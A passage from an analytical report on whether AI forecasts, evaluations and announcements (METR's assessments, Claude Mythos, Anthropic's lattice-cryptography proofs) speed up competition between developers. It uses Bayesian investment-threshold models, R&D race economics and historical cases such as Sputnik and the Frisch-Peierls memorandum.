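An earlier review suggests that released products can fill part of such a gap. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out, the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR (2026) found the case inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. METR still accepted the conclusion, because by then it had run its own tests and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any key field. Thousands of people can notice what a model does once it is on sale, whereas the company controls nearly all the evidence about an unreleased one.

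### Claude Mythos Preview, announced but not for sale

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card for it, but gave access only to selected customers. Most outsiders therefore learned about the model from documents, and their attempts to interpret those documents give some idea of what a rival can learn from an announcement alone.

Outsiders used the price of Mythos to estimate its size. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since a company can also charge more because it has few competitors or too few chips. If the size estimate is right, rivals can infer from the price that a bigger model was worth building.

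The benchmark scores also put Mythos ahead of the trend in programming. Todd estimated that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about six hours, which would amount to six months of progress in two months. He also offered less dramatic explanations. The result could be a fluke, Anthropic could have caught up after lagging on Epoch's index, or it could have made an unusually large increase in training compute. In the last case, the jump would bring future progress forward without changing the long-run pace. A competitor would plan quite differently depending on which explanation was right, but could not tell which from the published scores.

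Some readers went further. One analysis on a discussion forum converted the jump in Epoch's index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, starting from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6:

$$12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87 \text{ hours}$$

The estimate of 87 hours, more than two working weeks, was probably much too high, because in November METR's figure for newer public models was still only about one week. A rival that believed the estimate would have thought it was much further behind than it was. When people cannot try a system, its announcement can lead them to overestimate it.

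Anthropic's claims about productivity were harder still to interpret. The company had reported that Mythos made its technical staff about four times as productive, and said it took the figure seriously. On a straightforward reading, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the model would be as useful as having every employee think, write and attend meetings at four times the normal speed. The post describes this as very unlikely, but says convincing evidence for it would radically shorten its author's timelines. So the claim would have given a rival a strong reason to hurry only if the rival trusted it.

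Restricting access therefore kept most rivals from measuring how often the model failed or trying it on their own problems, though they knew that Anthropic had a strong model, what it charged and how it scored. The announcement still created most of the demonstration hazard that a launch would have, at least among readers who believed the scores.

### A proof from a model that nobody can buy

On 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's essay, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in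 quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows only somewhat faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the group expects the attack to improve.

Competitors had no product to test, but they could check the mathematics themselves, because the proofs are in a form that the program Lean can verify line by line. The proofs are therefore a full demonstration, and in one respect a better one than a product launch, because a correct proof stays correct no matter who checks it. With Mythos, by contrast, most outsiders had to trust the scores.

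The proofs leave out much of what a product would show. A customer can measure how often a product fails, whereas a published proof is a success that somebody chose to publish. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts has a more than 99% chance of proving it at least once in 5,000. The finished proof looks the same as one from a model that succeeds every time. Without knowing the number of attempts and their cost, a rival knows that an AI can do such research but can't tell whether it is cheap enough to be worth copying.

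The lattice papers also create a risk unrelated to competition among AI companies. They explain the attack itself, so anyone who wants to improve it can start from there, which goes beyond demonstration hazard. A purer case of demonstration hazard came up in the same week. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency distinguished Anthropic's work from unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. Those discoveries had led American officials to urge a faster switch to new encryption, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The officials kept the method secret, but attackers now know there is something to find.

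The lattice proofs, the Mythos scores and METR's doubling all gave rivals information about something that already existed and that they could not have learned from any product on sale. Such reports can add hazard even if products reveal what is achievable. But the hazard comes from disclosing a present fact, usually one that only people with inside access know, and a forecaster who works from public data has no such fact to disclose. When Mowshowitz extrapolated from METR's assessment to full recursive self-improvement within a year, the new information was the doubling, and any competitor could have made the same extrapolation from it.

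Forecasts made inside a company may reveal research that its products do not. METR saw Anthropic's predictions of how a future model would score, and details of forecasts were among the things Anthropic removed. Those predictions presumably drew on training results that no outsider has, so a rival who read them might have been able to infer those results. The predictions would then be sensitive because they disclosed something about Anthropic's current research, even though they were about a model that did not exist yet.

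## How much can a forecast add once a product is public?

A forecaster who works only from public data has no secrets to reveal, but a developer who reads the forecast may still change its plans. A simple model, made for this report with invented numbers, helps show when this could happen.

Suppose a developer is considering a project that would cost $C$ and would be worth $V$ if it worked. The developer thinks it will work with probability $p$, and invests if

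$$pV > C$$

If the project costs 4 billion dollars and success is worth 10 billion, the investment threshold is a 0.4 chance of success. A developer that puts the chance at 0.2 will turn the project down.

New evidence changes $p$ through its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the project will work than if it won't. The ratio multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$. At 0.2 the odds are 0.25. If a competitor demonstrates the same capability, $p$ rises to nearly 1 and the developer invests. If someone instead publishes a forecast with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds double to 0.5 and $p$ rises to 0.33. The developer is now much more hopeful but still turns the project down. To change the decision, the forecast would need a ratio above

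$$\frac{C}{V-C}\times\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{4}{6}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 2.67$$

The required ratio falls quickly as the developer gets closer to the threshold.

| Developer's belief before the forecast | Likelihood ratio needed to change the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.7 |
| 0.10 | 6.0 |
| 0.20 | 2.67 |
| 0.35 | 1.24 |
| 0.60 | None, because the developer already invests |

### How a product can make a forecast matter more

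Now suppose that a competitor releases an AI agent that can finish week-long software tasks. A forecast about week-long tasks then adds nothing.

But a developer planning its next project may care more about month-long tasks, which no product can do yet. The agent is evidence about those too, since a system that can do week-long tasks is probably closer to doing month-long ones than a system that can only do hour-long tasks. Suppose it raises the developer's $p$ for the month-long project from 0.2 to 0.35, and the developer still declines. A forecast with a ratio of only 1.3 then raises $p$ to 0.41, and the developer spends 4 billion dollars. Without the product, the same forecast would have raised $p$ to about 0.25 and made no difference. If the product had raised $p$ to 0.6, the developer would have gone ahead without any forecast.

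The forecast would sway a more optimistic developer, one that started at 0.35, only if there were no product. It would invest after reading the forecast alone, but seeing the product raises its $p$ to 0.54, which is enough for it to invest without the forecast. With these numbers, the forecast can sway developers that started between 0.34 and 0.40 if there is no product, and those that started between 0.19 and 0.24 if there is one. The product changes which developers the forecast can sway, but may not reduce their number. Anyone who argues that products leave forecasts with little to add has to assume that few developers started between 0.19 and 0.24, and outsiders don't know companies' beliefs precisely enough to tell.

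In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, the economists Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) call two signals complements if having one makes the other more valuable in every possible decision, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable in every decision. The example of the two developers shows that a product and a forecast about the next capability can fit neither definition.

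The developer that the forecast persuades to start a project gains very little from it. At 0.41, its expected profit is only about 120 million dollars on an outlay of 4 billion. But the forecast has still added an entire project to the race, so its hazard can be out of proportion to what any developer would pay to read it.

Forecasts can also discourage developers. A developer at 0.41 that reads a forecast with a ratio of 0.9 drops to 0.39 and cancels. A forecaster who publishes every result will lead some developers to proceed and others to cancel. Near the threshold, a forecast can only change a decision by persuading developers just below it to proceed or those just above it to cancel. The net effect depends on which group is larger and on whether forecasters tend to publish only the exciting results.

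Assuming a sharp threshold exaggerates how often a forecast makes no difference. In Hussain's model in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, firms choose how much effort to put in, and their effort is proportional to their belief that the innovation is feasible. If a forecast raised every firm's belief from 0.2 to 0.33, effort would rise by two thirds. Hussain assumes that cost rises with the square of effort, so spending would nearly triple. A large training run is closer to an all-or-nothing choice, but a company can add researchers and small experiments a few at a time, and even a weak forecast might affect those decisions.

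### Counting the same evidence twice

The ratio of 1.3 needs a defense. If the forecaster computed the forecast entirely from public data, then anyone who had the data and reasoned perfectly could have computed it too. Let $D$ be the public data, $F$ the forecast and $Y$ the event that the project works. Since $D$ already determines $F$,

$$\frac{P(F \mid D, Y)}{P(F \mid D, \text{not } Y)} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

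An ideal reasoner who has already taken the data into account should not change its mind when it sees a forecast based only on that data. If the product has raised the reasoner's $p$ to 0.35, and the forecast only extrapolates from that product and earlier ones, then multiplying the odds by another 1.3 counts the same evidence twice.

A public product already reveals the capabilities behind a trend line, which is a good reason not to treat the trend line as a discovery. The forecast can still add hazard, because developers have not worked out everything that follows from public data, and a forecast saves them the effort. If a research director would have reached the same conclusion six months later, the most the forecast can do is bring the decision forward by six months. If the director would never have looked, the forecast may be responsible for the whole project. This is called attention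 hazard, and its size depends on how long the developer would otherwise have taken to notice.

(Many forecasts also contain the forecaster's own judgment, which a reader can't compute from the data. How much that judgment is worth depends on the forecaster's record and reasons.)

A careless developer might make the mistake in the objection and count the same evidence twice. In the example, the product has a likelihood ratio of about 2.15, which raises the developer's estimate from 0.2 to 0.35. If the developer then reads a forecast that only restates what the product implies, and applies the same ratio again, its estimate rises to 0.54 and it invests. At the correct estimate of 0.35, the project loses half a billion dollars on average. Repetition has the same effect. If a reader treats four reports that extend the same chart as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.3, their combined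 ratio is 2.86, which is enough to make a developer that started at 0.2 invest.

Stock traders seem to mistake summaries of public information for news. Gilbert, Kogan and colleagues (2012), in *Investor Inattention and the Market Impact of Summary Statistics*, studied the Leading Economic Index, a monthly summary of American economic indicators that the Conference Board, a business research group, compiles from already published figures. Seven of its ten components are available at least a day before the release. The Conference Board estimates the other three with a simple regression and publishes the whole method. Even so, between 1997 and 2009, stock futures rose when the index was good and fell when it was bad.

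Gilbert and colleagues found that the price move reversed completely during the following day, which suggests that investors already knew the original figures and mistook the index for additional news. If some investors had overlooked those figures and learned of them from the index, the price should have stayed at its new level. A trader who bought or sold ahead of each release and reversed the position afterwards would have earned nearly 8% a year before costs.

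Financial markets are only a loose comparison for AI. A company about to spend billions has weeks to check where a chart came from, while a futures trader has seconds. But the trader can reverse a mistake by the next afternoon, whereas a developer that has ordered chips or hired a team may find it cheaper to carry on. An error that would affect a stock price only briefly could therefore have a lasting effect on an AI race.

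### What a date is worth

The date in a forecast can matter as much as the probability.

Suppose that a capability will be worth 30 billion dollars on the day it arrives, and that the developer discounts future money continuously at 20% a year. If it arrives in $T$ years, its value today is

$$30e^{-0.2T}$$

which is about 4.1 billion for ten years and 13.5 billion for four. Let the project again cost 4 billion, payable now. With arrival in ten years, the developer would have to be 99% sure of success before investing. With arrival in four years, a 30% chance is enough. A developer that puts the chance at 0.35 will therefore refuse if it expects a ten-year wait and invest if a forecaster persuades it that the wait is four years, although its opinion about feasibility is the same as before. The argument about double counting applies here as well, but working out a date from scattered public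 results takes more effort than noticing that a product works.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5% a year the two values are 18 and 25 billion dollars, and a developer at 0.35 invests either way. Patient investors should care less about whether a capability comes in four years or ten, while a start-up that will run out of money in three years should care a great deal. A forecaster may also lead developers to cancel projects by persuading them that a capability is further off than they thought.

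An early forecast can lead a developer either to hurry or to leave the field to others. A forecaster who predicts that AI will do month-long projects by 2029 normally means the best system anywhere, which someone else may build. If the developer expects to share the market and earn 15 billion instead of 30, the value of arrival in four years falls to 6.7 billion. The developer then needs a 59% chance of success to enter, so it stays out if its chance is 35%.

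### Research races in which a rival's success is good news

*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) considers firms that race to make a discovery without knowing how hard it is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm falls behind and becomes less likely to win. But the rival's success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm had feared. Which effect is stronger depends on the case.

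Earlier models left out the encouraging effect. In some of them, Hussain explains, a firm gave up as soon as its rival pulled slightly ahead. In Choi's model, a firm that falls behind can speed up because it has just learned that something it thought might be impossible can be done. The model describes demonstration hazard mathematically, though Choi was writing about industrial research in general, not about anything dangerous.

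Firms can also learn from a lack of progress. In the model in Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), as time passes without a discovery, firms become pessimistic, cut their research spending and may leave the race.

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, use a similar setting and derive a threshold much like the one above. A firm pays $c$ per year for research. If the innovation is feasible, success arrives at a rate of $\lambda$ per year and earns a profit of $m$ per year forever, which is worth $m/r$ at an interest rate of $r$. Research is worth its cost as long as the firm's belief in feasibility is above

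$$p^* = \frac{rc}{\lambda m}$$

The threshold is 0.4, the same as in the first example, for a firm that spends $2 billion a year, would need two years on average to succeed, and expects a prize worth $10 billion.

In the one-off decision, a forecast changes nothing for a developer with a belief of 0.6, which invests either way. In this version, the forecast can also prolong the developer's research. If the developer works alone and has no success, its belief gradually falls to 0.4 after about 1.6 years, and it quits. If a forecast with a ratio of 1.3 had raised its starting belief to 0.66, it would have continued for about 2.1 years. The forecast therefore adds about six months of research when success is slow to come. Such persistence matters in work like DeepSeek's search for a training method.

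Awaya and Krishna's main result is that a poorly informed start-up can win the race more often than a well-informed incumbent, because the start-up learns from whether the incumbent stays in or quits, while the incumbent is too sure of its own information to learn from the start-up. AI developers can watch each other in the same way, through job advertisements, chip orders and papers. This gives them some evidence of what their rivals think is feasible even without a product or a forecast, so a forecast adds less.

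A demonstration can also turn out to be false. In 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Hussain recounts that they had not verified the experiment, partly because they had heard that an Italian team was close behind. Scientists elsewhere rushed to reproduce the result, but most failed, and research tapered off to a low level. The reaction suggests that rivals' effort at first depends on whether they believe a claim, and that checking comes later.

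Some of the best evidence on how firms respond to rivals comes from the drug industry. *Rival Signals and Project Selection* examines what led the fifteen largest pharmaceutical companies to move drugs from laboratory work to human trials from 1999 to 2016. A company was more likely to go ahead if a rival had a drug for the same condition in late development, and less likely if the rival's drug was still at an early stage. The paper's explanation is that a late-stage drug is evidence that the approach works, whereas an early-stage one is mostly a sign of competition.

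These are associations, and a late-stage rival may be a sign of a promising disease area. Still, they fit Choi's two effects well. A forecast about AI looks more like the early-stage drug, because a developer learns from it that others may succeed but gets little proof that anyone can. If AI companies behaved like drug companies, a forecast alone might discourage as many of them as it attracted.

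AI companies may not behave like that, because some fear losing more than they hope to gain. Suppose the developer in the first example would lose 5 billion dollars of existing business if the project is feasible and only a rival builds it. If the project is feasible, investing would then gain 10 billion and avoid a loss of 5 billion, so the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.27. The forecast with a ratio of 2, which left the developer's probability at 0.33 and so didn't lead it to invest before, is now enough. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. A developer in that position isn't comparing $pV$ with $C$, and may already be racing regardless of the forecasts.

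A recent case suggests that a company may need little evidence to start work on a problem. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. A rumor is weaker evidence than a demonstration and arguably weaker than a careful forecast. OpenAI could presumably have started earlier, so the rumor either made success seem more likely or made the company more anxious to be first. But a rumor may contain inside information, which a forecast from public data does not.

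Ding's model concerns messages from people with inside knowledge. A laboratory finds that its AI system has a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders, but because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, a rival can also take it as evidence that the laboratory has pulled ahead. In Ding's numerical example, the rival starts out 22% sure that the laboratory has reached an advanced milestone, and would benefit from speeding up only if it were more than 60% sure. If the law required laboratories to publish all such findings, each one would raise the rival's belief to 70%.

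Voluntary warnings are less informative because advanced laboratories have more to lose from being chased and so stay silent more often. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of the advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. After a warning, the rival puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at exactly 60%, and it speeds up 61% of the time. If it always sped up, more of the advanced laboratories would stay silent, warnings would be less informative, and chasing would no longer be worthwhile. With a larger reward, the rival's estimate after a warning is nearly the same, at 61%, but it speeds up every time. Measuring only how a message changes beliefs can therefore miss a large change in behavior, as it can in the simpler model when a small change in belief crosses the threshold.

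The mechanism depends on the sender knowing something the rival doesn't, so it would not apply to an outside analyst who extends a published chart.

### Does it help if everyone knows who is ahead?

The models so far are about whether a developer invests. A developer can also respond to news by cutting corners on safety, in which case more knowledge may be good or bad. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study this choice in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They model two states racing to build a dangerous technology. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives advanced AI as the main example.

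Each state has a research capability $x$, drawn at random, and picks a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is $k = x - s$. State $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. The decisiveness of the race, $m$, is how reliably the better performer wins. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance wins 52% of the time if $m$ is 1 and 88% if $m$ is 20. The last parameter, enmity, is how much a state minds if its rival succeeds.

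Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows either capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. Public knowledge can lower or raise the risk. If the states learn that their capabilities are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to take risks and the stronger one can be careful. If they learn that their capabilities are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, and with enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead in capability chooses full safety, but one that is only 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of one third, which gives it a two-thirds chance of causing a disaster.

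Which effect is larger depends on $m$. For one set of values, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous when $m$ is higher. Ignorance is never worse than private knowledge in this model. A state that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it rarely does. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded in 2016 that public knowledge could be more dangerous than private knowledge, but they assumed the more capable competitor was certain to win.

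Both kinds of information appeared in October 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a public demonstration, and the United States gave its own delayed satellite program priority and reached orbit four months later. Also that October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", which nobody in Washington could check. The US Air Force had privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Air Force estimate was a forecast, and better public information about Soviet capabilities might have made it less frightening.

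Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can't show whether news persuades anyone to join the race or spend more, because it fixes each state's budget and assumes that both have already entered. They acknowledge this, and in a summary of their work they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. Public information could still attract new competitors even if it makes existing ones more careful.

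Developers normally learn how far behind a particular rival they are from products and benchmark scores, not from forecasts. A forecast is more likely to affect their view of $m$, the decisiveness of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that competitors will think small leads matter more if they believe progress will be fast and certain, and they warn that unfounded hype about AI could lead competitors to take needless risks. If they are right, a confident forecast of an early date could make a race more dangerous even if no company changed its total spending.

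There is also a case for openness about what companies have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research independently improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, they hold back purely out of self-interest to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, and which one does depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

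Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their internal progress until they deploy it. This makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Reports like METR's assessment of Anthropic could shorten that delay, and may help rivals hold back as well as encourage them to catch up. An outside forecaster can't provide the same reassurance, because a guess about what a competitor will have next year doesn't verify that it is holding back today. Development has no direct cost in this model, so a firm never has to ask whether the technology is feasible enough to be worth the money.

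## Can a forecast be as convincing as a demonstration?

Evidence is convincing when it would be hard to produce unless the claim were true. A company could hardly sell an AI agent that finishes week-long tasks without having built one, and any buyer can check by giving it a week's work. But anyone can write "AI will finish month-long tasks by 2029", whether or not it is true, and readers can't check until then. The product therefore has a very high likelihood ratio, while the bare prediction's is close to 1.

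Demonstrations can mislead people too, as the announcement of cold fusion did in 1989. But other scientists could try to repeat that experiment, and most of them lost interest when their attempts failed. Readers of a forecast have no experiment to repeat, so at best they can check its data and reasoning, if the forecaster has published them.

Specific forecasts are more useful than vague ones because they can be proved wrong. Almost any future would fit the prediction that AI will transform work within a decade, but a forecast that gives a number and a month can be checked when that month arrives. Until then, its precision is not evidence that the forecast is correct, because a precise figure is as easy to write as a rough one.

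### Who makes the forecast

Most untested ideas fail. In the essay *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that academics seldom publish negative results, so several doctoral students may already have tried and abandoned a simple idea that seems untested. A developer is therefore right to discount a stranger's suggestion until someone shows it working. Millidge thought people in AI safety treated too many ideas as dangerous, and wanted them to require strong evidence first, including evidence that the idea works on real systems at scale.

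Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a forum comment that the danger depends on who is speaking and to whom. He expected that someone had already proposed whatever breakthrough will lead to transformative AI, and that few people had taken notice. An unknown person who names the right breakthrough today probably does no harm, because "random people make claims like that all the time and nobody listens". A leader of the field who said the same thing in a keynote speech might do harm, and so might someone who controls research funding.

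Byrnes had made a related remark in a 2021 discussion about whether publishing dates for advanced AI was dangerous. He thought a forum post with a date in it was harmless. But in his view, a famous AI researcher or politician who declared in a prominent newspaper article that a focused project could build general AI today would have to consider whether they were contributing to a worldwide sprint.

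A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the speaker can matter. Suppose that a reliable forecaster predicts success for 80% of the projects that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail. An unreliable forecaster predicts success half the time in both cases. If a reader puts the chance that a forecaster is reliable at $g$, a prediction of success has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.8g + 0.5(1-g)}{0.2g + 0.5(1-g)}$$

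The ratio is 1.27 for a stranger with a $g$ of 0.2 and 3.35 for a respected expert with a $g$ of 0.9. A developer that needs a ratio of 2.67 to start a project, like the one in the threshold model, would act on the expert's prediction but ignore the same prediction from the stranger. Complete trust would raise the ratio only to 4, because even reliable forecasters are sometimes wrong, and a working product would still be far more convincing.

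Forecasters can earn such trust, but slowly. With these numbers, each correct prediction multiplies the odds that the forecaster is reliable by 1.6, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.4. The stranger would need eight correct predictions in a row to be trusted as much as the expert, or about 19 predictions if they were right as often as a reliable forecaster usually is. Someone who only makes predictions about 2035 can't build that record in time to influence anyone's plans for 2027.

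Many readers treat fame as a substitute for a track record. A developer who doubts a famous person's article may still hurry just because they worry that competitors believe it, an effect the calculation leaves out.

### How the forecasts of 2026 have done

Cotra explained her January forecast. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently, and put the middle 60% of her probability between 15 and 40 hours.

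Claude Opus 4.6 soon made this forecast look too low. Its time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra put little weight on the exact figure, but she noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

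METR's November figure of one work week is roughly 40 hours. That is more than her January median but less than double it, and so far it is less than half her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the year isn't over. Still, her first forecast was not as bad as she thought in March, and her correction may have gone too far.

Other forecasters have expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have brought eight-hour horizons by August. Horizons did grow faster than before, doubling about every 135 days compared with 210 historically, but without the very large jumps he had thought possible. Since forecasters err in both directions, a rival can't correct their dates just by making them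 all earlier.

The largest recent change came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly an AI that a company would rather use with no human researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. In August, the member who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

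METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. METR attributed about 80% of a doubling to AI, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 ($2^{0.8}$). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

Professional forecasters moved their dates by about a year when a trusted evaluator reported on the present. They trusted that report over their own model, even though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence and they could not check it. A rival company would probably also find a present fact much more persuasive than a forecast.

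Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods draw on recent information from or about Anthropic, such as staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and a company graph of automated tasks. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several methods will be wrong in the same direction.

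Naam replied eleven days later that the horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 to 41 times longer than those OpenAI and Google had found in their own work. In one comparison, for 1 September, he extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

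Naam's ratios have weaknesses of their own. He reconstructed the horizons from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, which may not be the best basis, and he had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the others. He also discusses the objection that some tasks in real work may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks a company's staff give to a model, the model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon could look tiny even if it were very capable.

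A forecaster's record can depend heavily on the measure, as it does for *AI 2027*. By Naam's calculation, the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times longer than those at OpenAI and Google. But according to Lifland and colleagues, AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. A rival could find reasons both to trust and to distrust the scenario's authors.

### What METR's chart can support

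Many of these forecasts start from METR's chart, so they can be no more reliable than the chart. One of the measure's main authors described its limits for METR in January. Time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a computer screen, partly because models interpret images poorly. One model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was only about two minutes.

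A ten-hour horizon means a 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks. Some work is worth automating only above 98%, so a manager can't necessarily hand over tasks of that length. To measure horizons at 99%, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, but its original set had about 170 in total. The note still reaffirms the long-run trend of horizons doubling every six to seven months.

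Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart supports no meaningful conclusions. Much of his criticism concerns the people METR timed to measure the length of each task. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got only about three successful attempts per task for the largest group of tasks. It also paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it offered bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than such people. Witkin adds that some models had probably seen solutions to the tasks during training, and that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were the most like real work.

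Witkin also complains that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, which he expects to be enormous. ErnestScribbler later included that uncertainty and found that the intervals for each model's horizon widened by only 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, the opposite of what Witkin would have predicted. But if METR timed the wrong people, this kind of reanalysis cannot correct for it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

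Witkin is right that if METR's errors grew with the length of the task, they could slow the trend as well as shift it, but growth would still be exponential. METR's tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of human times, or about 13.3 doublings. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest. The true range would then be 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become about eight and a half. If the longest times were 18 times too long, which is the most extreme of the figures for METR's engineers, the doubling time would be about ten months.

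It is harder to tell whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to other work. Most of the original tasks had answers that a computer could check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to other work, since its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics.

METR addressed part of this problem in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

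The chart gives developers of programming agents good evidence that agents will soon handle longer tasks. It gives much weaker evidence to a company that hopes to automate the choice of research directions, a task where nobody can quickly check whether the model chose well.

### The memorandum that changed the British government's mind

A short memorandum written in March 1940 by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls is probably the best example of a forecast that led a government to act. It described an atomic bomb that nobody had yet built. By then, however, nuclear fission had already been publicly demonstrated.

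That demonstration was fission. In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium. Frisch and his aunt, Lise Meitner, explained that the uranium nucleus had split and released an enormous amount of energy. If each split also released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. By the middle of 1939, physicists in every major country knew this.

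Most of them still doubted that a bomb was practical. Niels Bohr and four colleagues discussed it in April 1939 and concluded that it was impractical. In Britain, the government's scientific adviser Henry Tizard put the odds against success at 100,000 to 1. The French physicist Francis Perrin had estimated that a chain reaction would need about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide, or 12 tonnes with a casing to reflect neutrons back, which was far too heavy for an aircraft. By February 1940, the physicist George Thomson had failed to start a chain reaction in ordinary uranium and decided the work was not worth pursuing.

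Ordinary uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Frisch asked what would happen in a sphere of pure uranium-235. To keep the reaction going, enough neutrons must hit another nucleus before they escape through the surface. The sphere therefore has to be large enough in relation to the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits something:

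$$\ell = \frac{1}{n\sigma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nuclei per cubic centimeter and $\sigma$ is the cross-section, the effective target area of each nucleus. Frisch assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter, which gives an $n$ of about $3.8 \times 10^{22}$. A laboratory in Paris had published a cross-section of about $10^{-23}$ square centimeters. With these values, $\ell$ is 2.6 centimeters.

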